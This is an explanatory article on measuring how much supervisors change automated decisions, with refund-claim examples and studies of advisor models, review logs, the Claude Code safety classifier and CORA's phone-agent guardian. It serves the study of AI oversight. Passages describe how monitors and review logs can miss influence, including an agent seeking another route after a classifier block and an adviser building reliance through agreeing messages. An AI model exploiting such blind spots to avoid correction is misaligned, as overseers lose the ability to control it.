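# Measuring how much a supervisor changes an automated policy's decisions

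## Base policies, supervisors and the ways they are joined

Many automated systems work under supervision. A program that writes software can ask a more capable model for advice, a radiologist can correct a report drafted by an image-reading tool, and a safety driver can take over from a self-driving car during a test. Measuring how much a supervisor changes a system's decisions requires comparing what the system did under supervision with what it would have done alone. The latter is rarely recorded, so the people who run these systems mostly count events such as requests for help, rejected proposals and takeovers. The meaning of these counts depends on how the system and its supervisor work together.

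### Policies, supervisors and decision points

In reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act by trial and error, a *policy* is a rule that takes in a situation and returns an action. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees is following a policy. So is a lender's system that refuses a loan when the risk score is above a cut-off. Robot controllers also have policies, as do language-model agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some policies involve chance, so the same situation can produce different actions on different runs.

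The *base policy* is the automated system as it would act without a supervisor. That condition is hard to meet when supervision has lasting effects. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model partway through a task, and notes that one piece of advice can affect the agent's later actions and even which later occasions for advice arise. So after the first consultation, the log no longer shows the base policy on its own, even at steps where the agent consulted no one.

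The *supervisor* is the person, model or fixed rule that can advise the base policy or replace its action. The term describes a role, and a supervisor need not have better judgment than the base policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats human oversight as a role, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes is both user and overseer. Engineers often build software supervisors as a separate layer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot design in which the agent plans and proposes actions, and a governance layer outside the agent determines whether, when and how they may go ahead.

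A *decision point* is a moment when the base policy is about to act and the supervisor could be involved. When a program handles applications one by one, each application is a natural decision point. Long tasks have no such obvious unit, so someone has to choose one. Sowietzki and colleagues chose three kinds of moment: before each new instruction to the working model, when stalled progress forces a new plan, and just before delivery of the final result. If they had counted every tool call as a decision point, the same agent asking for the same advice would have appeared to ask far less often, because its requests would have been divided by a larger number of decision points.

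*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces attempts to classify the division of labour between people and machines back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, written for undersea teleoperation, and counts the familiar levels of driving automation among the later examples. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its levels after the user's role. The user can be a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise, an approver of consequential actions, or an observer with an emergency off switch. These roles correspond roughly to advising on request, reviewing, and stepping in unasked. For counting changed decisions, these arrangements differ mainly in who starts the exchange and who has the final say.

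### Advice on request

In one arrangement, the base policy starts the exchange with the supervisor and makes the final decision. For example, a supermarket's ordering program has to decide how much ice cream to buy for the weekend. It can message the store manager, who knows that there is a street fair on Saturday. The program then places whatever order it chooses, and the manager can't cancel it.

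Software developers now use this arrangement to save money. In the version that Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes, a cheaper model, the executor, runs the whole task and consults a stronger model when it meets a decision it can't reasonably solve. The executor's final say is a real one. On a software-engineering benchmark, Sowietzki and colleagues found that the commonest failure left in their system was an executor that had received relevant advice and not acted on it. (In their system a small separate controller picks the moment to consult, so the part that asks need not be the part that acts. A robotaxi that puts a question to a remote assistant is another variant.)

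A log of this arrangement records the request, the advice and what the base policy did next, but the documentation of Anthropic's *Advisor tool* shows that much of this can be missing. The log records each call and the number of tokens the adviser used, tokens being the units of text by which Anthropic bills. If a call fails, the log records an error and the executor (the base policy) continues without help, so there can be more requests than answers. When the adviser is the newest Opus model, the advice comes back encrypted, so the developer can count the consultations and work out their cost but can't read the advice. The request has no content, because the executor signals only that it is requesting advice and the server forwards the transcript. The executor doesn't have to state what it was about to do. Unless the developer makes it commit to a choice before it asks, nobody can tell afterwards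 whether the advice differed from what it would have done.

### Review

An e-mail program drafts a reply, but only its user can send it. The user reads the draft and then sends, rewrites or deletes it. The program is the base policy, which proposes an action, and the user is the supervisor, who makes the final decision. If the supervisor replaces the proposed action with another, this is called an *override*.

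Review leaves the best record of the three arrangements, because the proposal and the final action both pass through the supervisor and can be logged together. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI decision, and separately to log review decisions in general. The log has to include approvals because an organisation that recorded only overrides couldn't calculate what share of reviewed decisions they made up.

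An approval in the log shows that somebody clicked, but not that they reviewed the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Both files show a human decision, but in the ICO's view only the successful candidate's application had meaningful human involvement.

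### Stepping in unasked

An *intervention* is an event in which the supervisor blocks or replaces the policy's action, or takes over, without a request. For example, a car is on cruise control on the motorway when a lorry starts to drift across the lane marking, and the driver brakes. The driver acts without a request for help or a proposed action to review. The cruise control's action stands by default, but the driver can override it at any time.

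The supervisor can also be automated. Qin and colleagues cite Simplex, an older engineering design in which a thoroughly verified controller can override one that performs better but is less thoroughly verified. Robotics researchers build safety shields on a similar idea.

Constant watching takes a lot of human time, which has led to a mixed form where the system asks for help, as it would for advice, but the person who answers takes the controls. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, calls methods where the system calls for the person "robot-gated" and those where a person decides when to take over "human-gated". One robot-gated method, ThriftyDAgger, hands control to a human when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a set limit on human effort. If a report mentions only "requests for help", readers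 can't tell whether the person gave advice or took control.

California used to require manufacturers testing self-driving cars to log takeovers. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, they had to report each year who had initiated each switch out of autonomous mode (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), the type of road, the facts that caused the switch, and the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. The rule used miles instead of a count of decisions because driving doesn't come in separate decisions. Manufacturers did not have to report what the car would have done if it had stayed in autonomous mode.

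*MILE* (2025), a method for training robots on human interventions, starts from the observation that a person has to step in before seeing the robot's action, and so acts on a belief about what the robot will do. The decision also depends on the effort of intervening and on the stakes. A person who would take the controls when the robot is handling a glass jar may let the same clumsy movement pass with something that doesn't break. A takeover is therefore evidence about the supervisor's expectations as much as about the robot. The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret, because the log looks the same whether the supervisor was watching and satisfied or wasn't watching at all.

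When the supervisor is software, review and intervention are harder to tell apart. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the replacement, an automated classifier that checks each action before it runs and blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. This is review by a model, since every action waits for the classifier's decision. But if the system recorded only the blocks, the record would look just like a log of interventions.

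The same people can also move from one arrangement to another. An Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. Counting only approvals would miss the supervision these users do by interrupting.

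### Why people count these events

One reason to measure how much a supervisor changes a policy's decisions is to judge the policy. If a test driver often has to take over, the car presumably drives badly. California collected takeover reports for years before replacing them. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new reports cover only takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

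Others use the counts to judge the supervisor. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, and it interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone can't establish this. A separate experiment makes the interpretation persuasive. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The right answer was therefore known in advance, unlike in the everyday approval count, and only 143 testers refused the command.

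A more modest reason is to manage staffing and cost. Reviewers need time, and adviser models are billed by the token. The ICO's guidance calls for manageable caseloads, and the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, suggests a maximum workload for each shift. For this purpose, the raw number of consultations or reviews is the right measure, because a useless consultation takes as much of the reviewer's time as a useful one.

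Finally, organisations count interventions to show that their oversight is real. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency as a possible indicator under a heading about treating oversight as a safeguard and not a formality. Anthropic similarly reports that its classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and cites this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect.

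One number often has to serve all four purposes, even though they call for different readings of it. The EDPS checklist says that frequent overrides can help show that human review is not a formality, but it also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to function correctly is deficient and should not go into production. Both statements can be true, since a reviewer can do good work on a bad system. But someone who has only the override count can't tell a good reviewer of a bad system from a meddlesome reviewer of a good one. A report that gives such a count should at least state what triggered the overrides and who had the final say. Stating what the base policy was going to do, if that is known, would help at least as much.

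### A worked case: 10,000 refund claims

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to settle 10,000 refund claims. Each claim is one decision point, at which the agent can pay in full, pay in part, or refuse. Exactly one of these actions is right for each claim, the one required by the shop's terms given all the facts. The agent working alone is the base policy, and it gets 9,000 claims right and 1,000 wrong. To obtain these figures, the shop would have to run the agent on the claims with no reviewer available and then have someone carefully check every result.

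The agent may consult a reviewer, a stronger and more expensive model that makes fewer mistakes but still makes some. The agent chooses when to ask for advice and makes the final decision.

For example, a customer might ask for a full refund on a kettle that arrived with a dented lid. The agent initially decides to refuse because the claim is two days late. It asks the reviewer, who says the deadline doesn't apply to damage in transit and recommends a partial refund. The agent can then give the partial refund or still refuse. An ordinary log would include the agent's request for advice, the advice and the final action. A full record would also include the agent's initial decision and the right answer, as established by a later check.

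Because there are three possible actions, the agent and the reviewer can disagree and both be wrong. If the shop's terms called for a full refund on the kettle, neither refusal nor part payment would be right, and an agent that followed the reviewer's advice would have changed its decision without correcting it.

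## Counting consultations, disagreements and changed decisions separately

Suppose the refund agent asks the reviewer about 2,000 of the 10,000 claims. The reviewer recommends what the agent had already decided on 1,600 of them and something different on the other 400. The agent follows the differing advice 300 times and keeps its own decision 100 times. A report could truthfully give the reviewer's influence as 20% (the share of claims the agent asked about), 75% (the share of disagreements in which the agent changed its decision) or 3% (the share of all claims in which the agent changed its decision).

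The *consultation rate* is the share of decision points at which the agent asks for advice, here 20%. The *disagreement rate* is the share of consultations in which the advice differs from the action the agent had chosen, which is 400 out of 2,000, or 20% again. The *adoption rate* is the share of differing advice that the agent acts on, 300 out of 400, or 75%. Multiplying the three gives the *changed-decision rate*, the share of all decision points at which the final action differs from the base policy's because of the supervisor:

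changed-decision rate = consultation rate × disagreement rate × adoption rate

3% = 20% × 20% × 75%

In the formula, the 2,000 consultations and the 400 disagreements cancel out, leaving 300 changed decisions out of 10,000. The formula holds as long as every changed decision comes from the agent following advice that differs from its plan, but some cases don't fit. In the kettle example, the agent might plan to refuse, receive a recommendation to refund part of the price, and then refund all of it. The advice changed the decision, but the agent didn't do what the reviewer recommended. Whoever keeps the count has to decide whether that is an adoption, and if there are many such cases, it is better to list them separately.

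Now take a second agent that asks about only 300 claims. The reviewer disagrees with it every time, and the agent always gives way.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | 20% | 3% |
| Disagreement rate | 20% | 100% |
| Adoption rate | 75% | 100% |
| Changed-decision rate | 3% | 3% |

The reviewer changes 300 decisions in both systems, although the shop pays for 2,000 consultations in one and 300 in the other. By consultation rate alone, the first agent looks almost seven times as dependent on its reviewer. (Whether the 300 changes are improvements is a separate matter.)

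The three rates tend to move together, so a designer may not be able to change one without changing the others. If the first agent started asking about easier claims, the reviewer would probably disagree less often. The price of advice can also affect how much people use it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites earlier research in which people made more use of advice they had paid for than of free advice of the same quality. So if a company raises the price of consultations to reduce their number, the adoption rate may go up.

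A consultation rate can mix up how often people ask for advice with how often they get it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants, who in some rounds could see an AI assistant's forecast only if they typed in a code before time ran out. With four-character codes, participants tried to get the advice in 53.6% of rounds and succeeded in 50.7%. With ten-character codes, they tried in 42.4% and succeeded in 24.6%. Attempts fell by 11 percentage points and successes by 26, so anyone who logged only the successes would have greatly underestimated participants' interest in advice. The longer codes may not explain the whole fall, because everyone met the codes in the same order and with different tasks. In the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained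 it every time. Sowietzki and colleagues also treat the choice of when to consult as a separate problem from whether the agent uses the advice.

The formula changes slightly for the other arrangements. When a supervisor reviews proposed actions and has the final say, there is no adoption step, so the changed-decision rate is the share of actions reviewed multiplied by the override rate. If the supervisor reviews every action, the changed-decision rate equals the override rate. When a supervisor intervenes without being asked, the intervention rate can be higher than the changed-decision rate. For example, a driver might brake half a second before the car would have braked on its own. That counts as an intervention, but the car would have stopped anyway.

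### The claims the agent didn't ask about

The reviewer disagreed with the agent on 20% of the claims it reviewed. That rate can't be applied to the 8,000 claims the reviewer didn't see, because the agent chose which claims to ask about. The reviewer would disagree less often on the rest if the agent is good at detecting when it is uncertain, but might disagree just as often if it isn't. The consultation log would look the same in both cases.

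A *random audit* can estimate how often the reviewer would disagree with the agent on the 8,000 claims decided without a consultation. The shop draws 500 of these claims at random and asks the reviewer about each, but doesn't act on the answers. Suppose the reviewer disagrees with the agent on 15 of them, or 3%. At that rate, there would be about 240 disagreements across the 8,000 claims. Adding the 400 from the consultations gives about 640 disagreements in 10,000 claims, or 6.4%. If the shop had assumed that the 20% disagreement rate from the consultations applied to every claim, it would have expected 2,000.

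The audit also shows where the reviewer loses influence. Of the 640 claims on which the two differ, the agent never asks about 240 and asks but doesn't follow the advice on another 100. The shop could make the agent ask about more of the claims on which they differ, or make it follow the advice more often. Without the audit, the shop would know only about the second option. Neither change is worth making until the shop knows how often the reviewer is right.

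The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only fifteen differences. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, or between about 150 and 390 differences among the unconsulted claims. Auditing four times as many claims would roughly halve the width of that interval.

The audit has to resemble a real consultation, or the two disagreement rates won't be comparable. If the reviewer normally sees the agent's planned decision, the reviewer should also see that decision in the audit, because knowing the plan may make it more inclined to agree. The audit answers also have to stay out of the agent's working context. In a long task, an agent that reads an audit answer at step 10 may act differently at step 11, which would make the audit a consultation.

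### What to log

The disagreement rate depends on the base policy's original choice, which the system has to record before the advice arrives. An agent that has just read a persuasive argument for a partial refund can't be relied on to report that it was going to refuse.

Research on how people use AI advice ran into the same difficulty, although there the AI advises and the person decides. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that some studies measured reliance by how often the person's final answer agreed with the AI's. This doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Other studies therefore ask for an initial answer, show the advice and then ask again. They report the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's.

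An agent can also be made to commit to a decision before it sees advice. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Fusion-MoA, a system in which one model, the executor, does all the work and three specialist models comment on its plans. Before each consultation, the executor writes a short memo that states its next action, the facts that support it and what remains unresolved. The specialists then comment after seeing the memo, the user's latest request and the last tool result. A typical consultation took 43 seconds, and writing the memo took up about four fifths of consultation time. Writing the memo may also change what the executor does next, so the memo may not record exactly what it would have done if left alone.

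Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard record for reviews in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft protocol for logging work that people and AI agents do together. Its override record includes the agent's original draft, an itemised list of the edits, the final version, the reviewer's name and reasons, and the policies that applied. Many systems save only the final text, so nobody can reconstruct what the reviewer changed.

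CHAP also has a "shadow" mode, which records an agent's output without delivering it. If people keep making the decisions, an organisation can compare the agent's choices with theirs before the agent has any effect. This resembles a random audit with the roles reversed, because the agent is the untested party.

### Per claim, per step, per mile

The changed-decision rate, like the consultation rate, depends on the choice of decision point. If the agent makes a dozen tool calls to settle each refund claim and the shop counts every call as a decision point, the 300 changed decisions are spread over 120,000 steps, and the rate drops from 3% to 0.25%.

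Counting by episode (a whole task from start to finish) instead raises the figure, because a single change marks the entire episode as changed. Suppose a supervisor changes 1% of an agent's steps, each independently. About 10% of ten-step episodes will then contain a change, and about 63% of hundred-step episodes. An agent that moves on to longer tasks will therefore seem to need more correction per task, even if its supervisor is no more likely to change any given step.

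For continuous activities such as driving, people divide the number of takeovers by distance or time, and the choice can change a comparison. Suppose the test drivers of two self-driving cars each take over once an hour, one on a motorway at 60 miles an hour and the other in a city centre at 15. The cars have the same number of takeovers per hour, but the city car has four times as many per mile. The hourly rate is useful for planning how many test drivers to employ, and the per-mile rate is useful for planning a delivery route.

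A report is more useful if it gives the raw counts along with the rate. With the number of changed decisions, steps, episodes and hours, readers can calculate whichever rate they need and see when two reports have used different denominators.

### When two actions count as different

So far the refund agent has had only three possible actions, so it is easy to tell whether two choices are the same. Most agents write text, call tools with detailed settings or choose numbers, so measuring disagreement requires a rule for what counts as a difference. The choice of rule can affect the measured disagreement rate more than the supervisor does.

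Many agents act differently when they repeat the same task, which complicates counting disagreements. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six language models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an e-mail and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each model ten times on each task with nothing changed. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which a model used its tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The settings it passed to those tools scored 0.69, and the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. If the supervisor were a second copy of the same model, it would therefore seem to disagree with the first occasionally or almost always, depending on whether one compared tools, settings or text.

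Yagubyan also found that a model completed 90% of the tasks correctly when it used its tools in nearly the same order every time, and 61% when the order varied more. Variation in the settings had no clear link to success, and much of it came from how the model phrased a search or wrote a date. For tasks like these, comparing the choice of tools is a better test of a real difference than comparing everything. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the exact figures will differ for newer ones.

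To allow for the agent's self-disagreement, the shop can rerun it on the 2,000 consulted claims with no reviewer. Suppose the agent changes its original decision on 120 of them, or 6%. The reviewer's disagreement rate was 20%, so the reviewer accounts for about 14 percentage points of that. The subtraction gives only a total and doesn't show which of the 400 disagreements were noise.

The reruns have to use the consulted claims rather than a sample of all claims, because agents are less consistent on unclear cases, which are presumably the ones they ask about. In Yagubyan's study, the similarity of settings fell from 0.72 on clearly specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately vague ones. The baseline also has to come from the same model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Llama models differed in consistency and ranked in the same order on a question-answering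 benchmark and a programming one.

Rewording also complicates the count. A reviewer who changes "We regret to inform you" to "I'm sorry to say" has edited the agent's letter but left its decision alone. CHAP has an optional field that marks whether an override preserved the original's intent. Shahid and colleagues distinguish overrides that refine how the agent expressed a decision from those that substitute a different decision. Many substitutions suggest that the agent decides badly, whereas many refinements suggest that only its wording is poor.

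It can be hard to tell an edit that preserves the intent from a substitution. In Shahid and colleagues' sample record, a reviewer warms up the tone of a reply to a customer with a damaged order and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The intent is marked as preserved, but a finance department might well consider the credit a new decision. The protocol leaves users to define the field, so an organisation needs a written rule, for instance that any change to what the customer receives is a substitution.

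Automatic comparisons of text still require judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and how similar the sentences and paragraphs are in meaning. Edit distance is easy to compute, but it can be small even when the decision is reversed, as with "We will refund you" and "We will not refund you."

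A supervisor and a policy can also agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose an agent and a reviewer each judge 100 simple claims, and each of them pays 90 and refuses 10. They agree to pay 85 and to refuse 5, so they agree on 90% of the claims, which sounds impressive. But if both had picked their 10 refusals at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%: both would pay 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would refuse 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

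kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it is 0.44, a much more modest result than 90% agreement. Kappa doesn't replace the disagreement rate, though, because the reviewer still differs from the agent on 10 claims, and those 10 customers would get a different answer if the agent always followed the reviewer. Kappa is more useful for checking that the judges, whether people or models, agree on when two actions differ, because the disagreement rate is unreliable if they don't.

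### Actions that differ by degrees

Sometimes an agent follows advice only partly. The supermarket's ordering program from earlier might plan to buy 40 boxes of ice cream, then order 58 after the manager recommends 100 because of the street fair. Counting this as a changed decision is correct, but it leaves out that the order rose by only 18 of the 60 extra boxes the manager recommended.

Psychologists who study advice use a measure called the *weight of advice*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the formula as (B − A) / (R − A), where A is the first answer, R is the recommendation and B is the final answer. The manager's recommendation differed from the ordering program's first order by 60 boxes, and the program moved 18 boxes toward it, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean the program ignored the manager, and 1 would mean it did exactly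 what the manager recommended.

The average in experiments with people, who tend to favour their own judgment, is also about 0.3. The measure is well established, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples. An average of 0.3 could result from three people in ten adopting the advice completely and the other seven ignoring it, so it doesn't show that people typically move 30% of the way. For a supermarket, ten branches ordering 58 boxes each is a very different outcome from three ordering 100 and seven ordering 40.

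The weight is also unreliable when the advice is close to the original answer. If the program planned 40 boxes, the manager suggested 41 and the program ordered 45 for some other reason, the weight would be 5. If the advice and the original answer are identical, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop cases with small gaps and cut off values below 0 or above 1, and these choices can affect the conclusion. Liu and Sinchaisri measured reliance on three sources of advice in two ways. Averaging the weight of advice, with gaps under five units left out, gave 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts for each source gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. The company's AI ranked lowest on the average but highest on the fitted weight, which depends more on rounds in which the advice was far from the initial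 forecast. The uncertainty ranges for the fitted weights overlap heavily, so neither ranking is very reliable.

For a policy that involves chance, one can compare the probabilities of its actions with and without the supervisor. Suppose the agent, run many times on the kettle claim, refuses in 90% of runs and pays part in 10%, and that with the reviewer available it refuses in 60% and pays part in 40%. The *total variation distance* between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.3 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.3, so the reviewer must have changed the outcome in at least 30% of runs. Subtracting self-disagreement gives 24% instead, because a run with the reviewer and a run without would differ 42% of the time, and two runs without the reviewer would differ 18% of the time. The subtraction needs fewer runs, with only one rerun per claim, but it is an approximation.

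### Two changes in 186 consultations

Yang and colleagues ran Fusion-MoA on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. The system convened the specialists at the start of each task, after every 16 rounds of tool use, and whenever the executor seemed to be repeating itself, so the executor didn't choose when to consult. That produced 222 rounds of consultation. In 36 of them the executor failed to produce its memo, mostly because it ran out of time, and it continued without advice. The specialists reviewed the other 186.

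In 166 of the 186 rounds, no specialist offered substantive advice. Most replies were a set phrase for having nothing to add. The other 20 rounds contained substantive advice, all of it deep into long tasks. The advice restated the executor's plan in eight of these rounds and proposed something else in 12. The executor partly adopted two of the 12 proposals and kept to its plan in the other ten cases. The disagreement rate was therefore 12 out of 186, or 6.5%, and the adoption rate was 2 out of 12, or 17%, if partial adoption counts. The advice changed the executor's next action in about 1% of the reviewed rounds. Those two changes occurred in 2% of the tasks and in less than 0.1% of the 2,482 responses in which the executor used a tool.

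One of the two was a good suggestion. The executor kept getting an error when it tried to look up protein sequences, and a specialist proposed printing the server's raw response. The response showed what was wrong with the query, and the executor had the sequences within two more calls.

Yang and colleagues also report how often the executor abandons its own plan when nobody has suggested that it should, which most studies don't measure. Judges who couldn't see the specialists' comments compared each memo with the executor's next action. The executor altered or dropped its plan in 3 of 12 rounds (25%) when the specialists had proposed something different, and in 30 of 75 (40%) when they had only confirmed the plan. With only 12 rounds in the first group, the difference could easily be chance. Attributing every mismatch to the specialists would give 33 changed decisions in these rounds, but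 their advice accounts for two.

The labels are reasonably reliable. Two AI-assisted passes agreed in 18 of 20 rounds on whether the advice departed from the plan (a kappa of 0.78), and in 85 of 96 on whether the executor followed the plan (0.80). They agreed less often, in 15 of 20 rounds (0.59), on what the executor had done with the advice, and the figure of two depends on that judgment.

Fusion-MoA completed 78 of the 89 tasks, and the executor without memos or specialists completed 62. Two half-adopted suggestions seem unlikely to explain the 16 extra tasks. Writing the memos may have helped. The comparison also favoured Fusion-MoA, because Yang and colleagues gave only Fusion-MoA more time on tasks it hadn't finished within the limit. They say that measuring the effect of the advice would require rerunning the same situations without it.

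### An "over-intervention rate" that counts every call

Published rates don't always measure what their names suggest. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for agents that operate a mobile phone. When the agent proposes an action, such as tapping "Send", a model called the Guardian estimates its risk. The action goes ahead if the risk is below a threshold; otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, make the agent think again or stop.

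CORA's "over-intervention rate" was 19.23% on a set of harmful tasks. The paper's appendix defines this rate as the share of all steps at which the system calls the Diagnostician, although the main text presents it as a way to track false positives on safe tasks. The rate therefore includes calls that prevent a harmful action as well as false alarms. It is closest to a consultation rate and does not show whether any of the interventions were excessive.

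On a second set of tasks, which had no harmful steps, the rate was 0.42%, and every call was a false alarm. Feng and colleagues also report a combined rate of 9.83%, which weights the two sets equally. Harmful tasks are presumably much rarer in real phone use. If they accounted for 1% of steps, the same system's combined rate would be about 0.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the interruptions fall almost entirely on harmful steps, but they compare harmful tasks with harmless tasks. A harmful task can include many harmless steps, such as opening an app, and the two rates don't show how many of the calls were for those steps.

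The paper's "goal achievement rate" has a similar problem. The paper defines it as the share of steps that the system allows, so a safety system that approved everything would score 100% whether or not the agent achieved anything. Readers have to look up the formulas to compare such figures between papers.

### Influence without disagreement

All the rates so far depend on a difference between the advice and the base policy's choice, but a supervisor can also affect a decision by agreeing with it. Suppose the refund agent is about to refuse a claim and consults the reviewer, who confirms the refusal. Without that confirmation, the agent might have reread the terms and approved the claim. The log shows a consultation, no disagreement and no changed decision, yet the consultation may have determined the outcome. Fusion-MoA's figures can't rule this out, because they show how often the executor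 departed from its plan after a confirmation, but not how often it would have done so after writing a memo and receiving no reply.

Long conversations make an adviser's influence harder to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when a person works through a problem with a language model, there may be no single moment when the person has one view and the model offers another. The model's earlier replies have already affected how the person frames the question and which options come to mind, so they have also influenced any "initial" decision recorded later.

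Advice can also affect how much weight later advice gets. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who starts asking an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help. Many of the directions may have matched the route the person would have taken anyway.

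Oberman's mathematical model of how people come to rely on advice is deliberately simple, and he hasn't tested it on people. In each round, a person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done alone. Each message can raise that probability by closing part of the gap between its current value and 1, and it can also fall over time. How much a message builds reliance doesn't depend on what it recommends. An adviser can therefore build reliance by recommending what the person was already going to do, and checking whether each of those messages changed the person's action will not detect this.

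Suppose a person initially follows the advice 20% of the time, each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%, and this effect doesn't fade. After ten messages that all match the person's own choice, the probability that they follow the advice is 72%. Over those ten rounds, the disagreement rate and the changed-decision rate are both zero. If the eleventh message recommends something different, the person is more than three times as likely to follow it as at the start.

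## What an override rate says about decision quality

The reviewer changed 300 of the refund agent's 10,000 decisions. To see whether customers got better answers as a result, the shop checks each of the 300 claims against its terms. It finds 210 *corrections*, where a wrong decision became right, and 60 *spoiled decisions*, where a right decision became wrong. In the other 30, one wrong decision replaced another.

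Working alone, the agent would have settled 9,000 claims correctly. The corrections add 210 and the spoiled decisions take away 60, which leaves 9,150, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. The 30 swaps make no difference, and neither do the 9,700 claims on which the decision stayed the same. The general formula is:

accuracy with supervision − accuracy without it = (corrections − spoiled decisions) / all decisions

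1.5 percentage points = (210 − 60) / 10,000

Unchanged decisions are the same with or without the reviewer, so the shop can measure the reviewer's effect by checking only the 300 claims where the reviewer changed the decision, instead of all 10,000. It needs to check a sample of the other claims only if it also wants to measure the agent's accuracy.

### One rate, many possible effects

Accuracy would have risen to 93% if all 300 changes had been corrections, and fallen to 87% if they had all made correct decisions wrong. A changed-decision rate of 3% is therefore compatible with anything from a 3-point loss in accuracy to a 3-point gain. The same limits apply to an override rate when a supervisor reviews every action. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI system is right two thirds of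 the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

The override rate does at least give an upper bound on how much a supervisor changes accuracy. A supervisor who overrides one action in a thousand can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. With only two options, every override either corrects a wrong decision or spoils a right one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. That is hard to achieve when the base policy is good. Suppose the base policy is right 90% of the time and a reviewer reverses 300 of 10,000 loan decisions at random. The reviewer will spoil about 270 decisions and correct about 30, lowering accuracy by 2.4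 percentage points.

Telling this reviewer to override less often would raise accuracy, although the reviewer would be no better at spotting mistakes. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a change to the process by accuracy alone. In the refund shop, two different changes could each bring accuracy to 92%, but one would lower the override rate and the other would raise it. Rewriting the instructions could prevent 50 of the 60 spoiled decisions, so that the reviewer changes 250 decisions in all. Giving the reviewer more information might instead produce 80 more corrections and 30 more spoiled decisions, for a total of 410 changes.

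Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If the 210 corrections each saved £10 on a kettle and the 60 spoiled decisions each cost £200 on a television, the reviewer would have saved £2,100 and lost £12,000. When the amounts vary this much, the shop should add up the money instead of counting claims.

### The advice the agent rejected

The 300 changes don't show whether the agent was right to reject the reviewer's advice on another 100 claims. When the shop checks those too, it can sort all 400 disagreements by who was right:

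| | Agent followed the advice | Agent rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the advice was right | 210 | 55 | 265 |
| Only the agent's first choice was right | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Neither was right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

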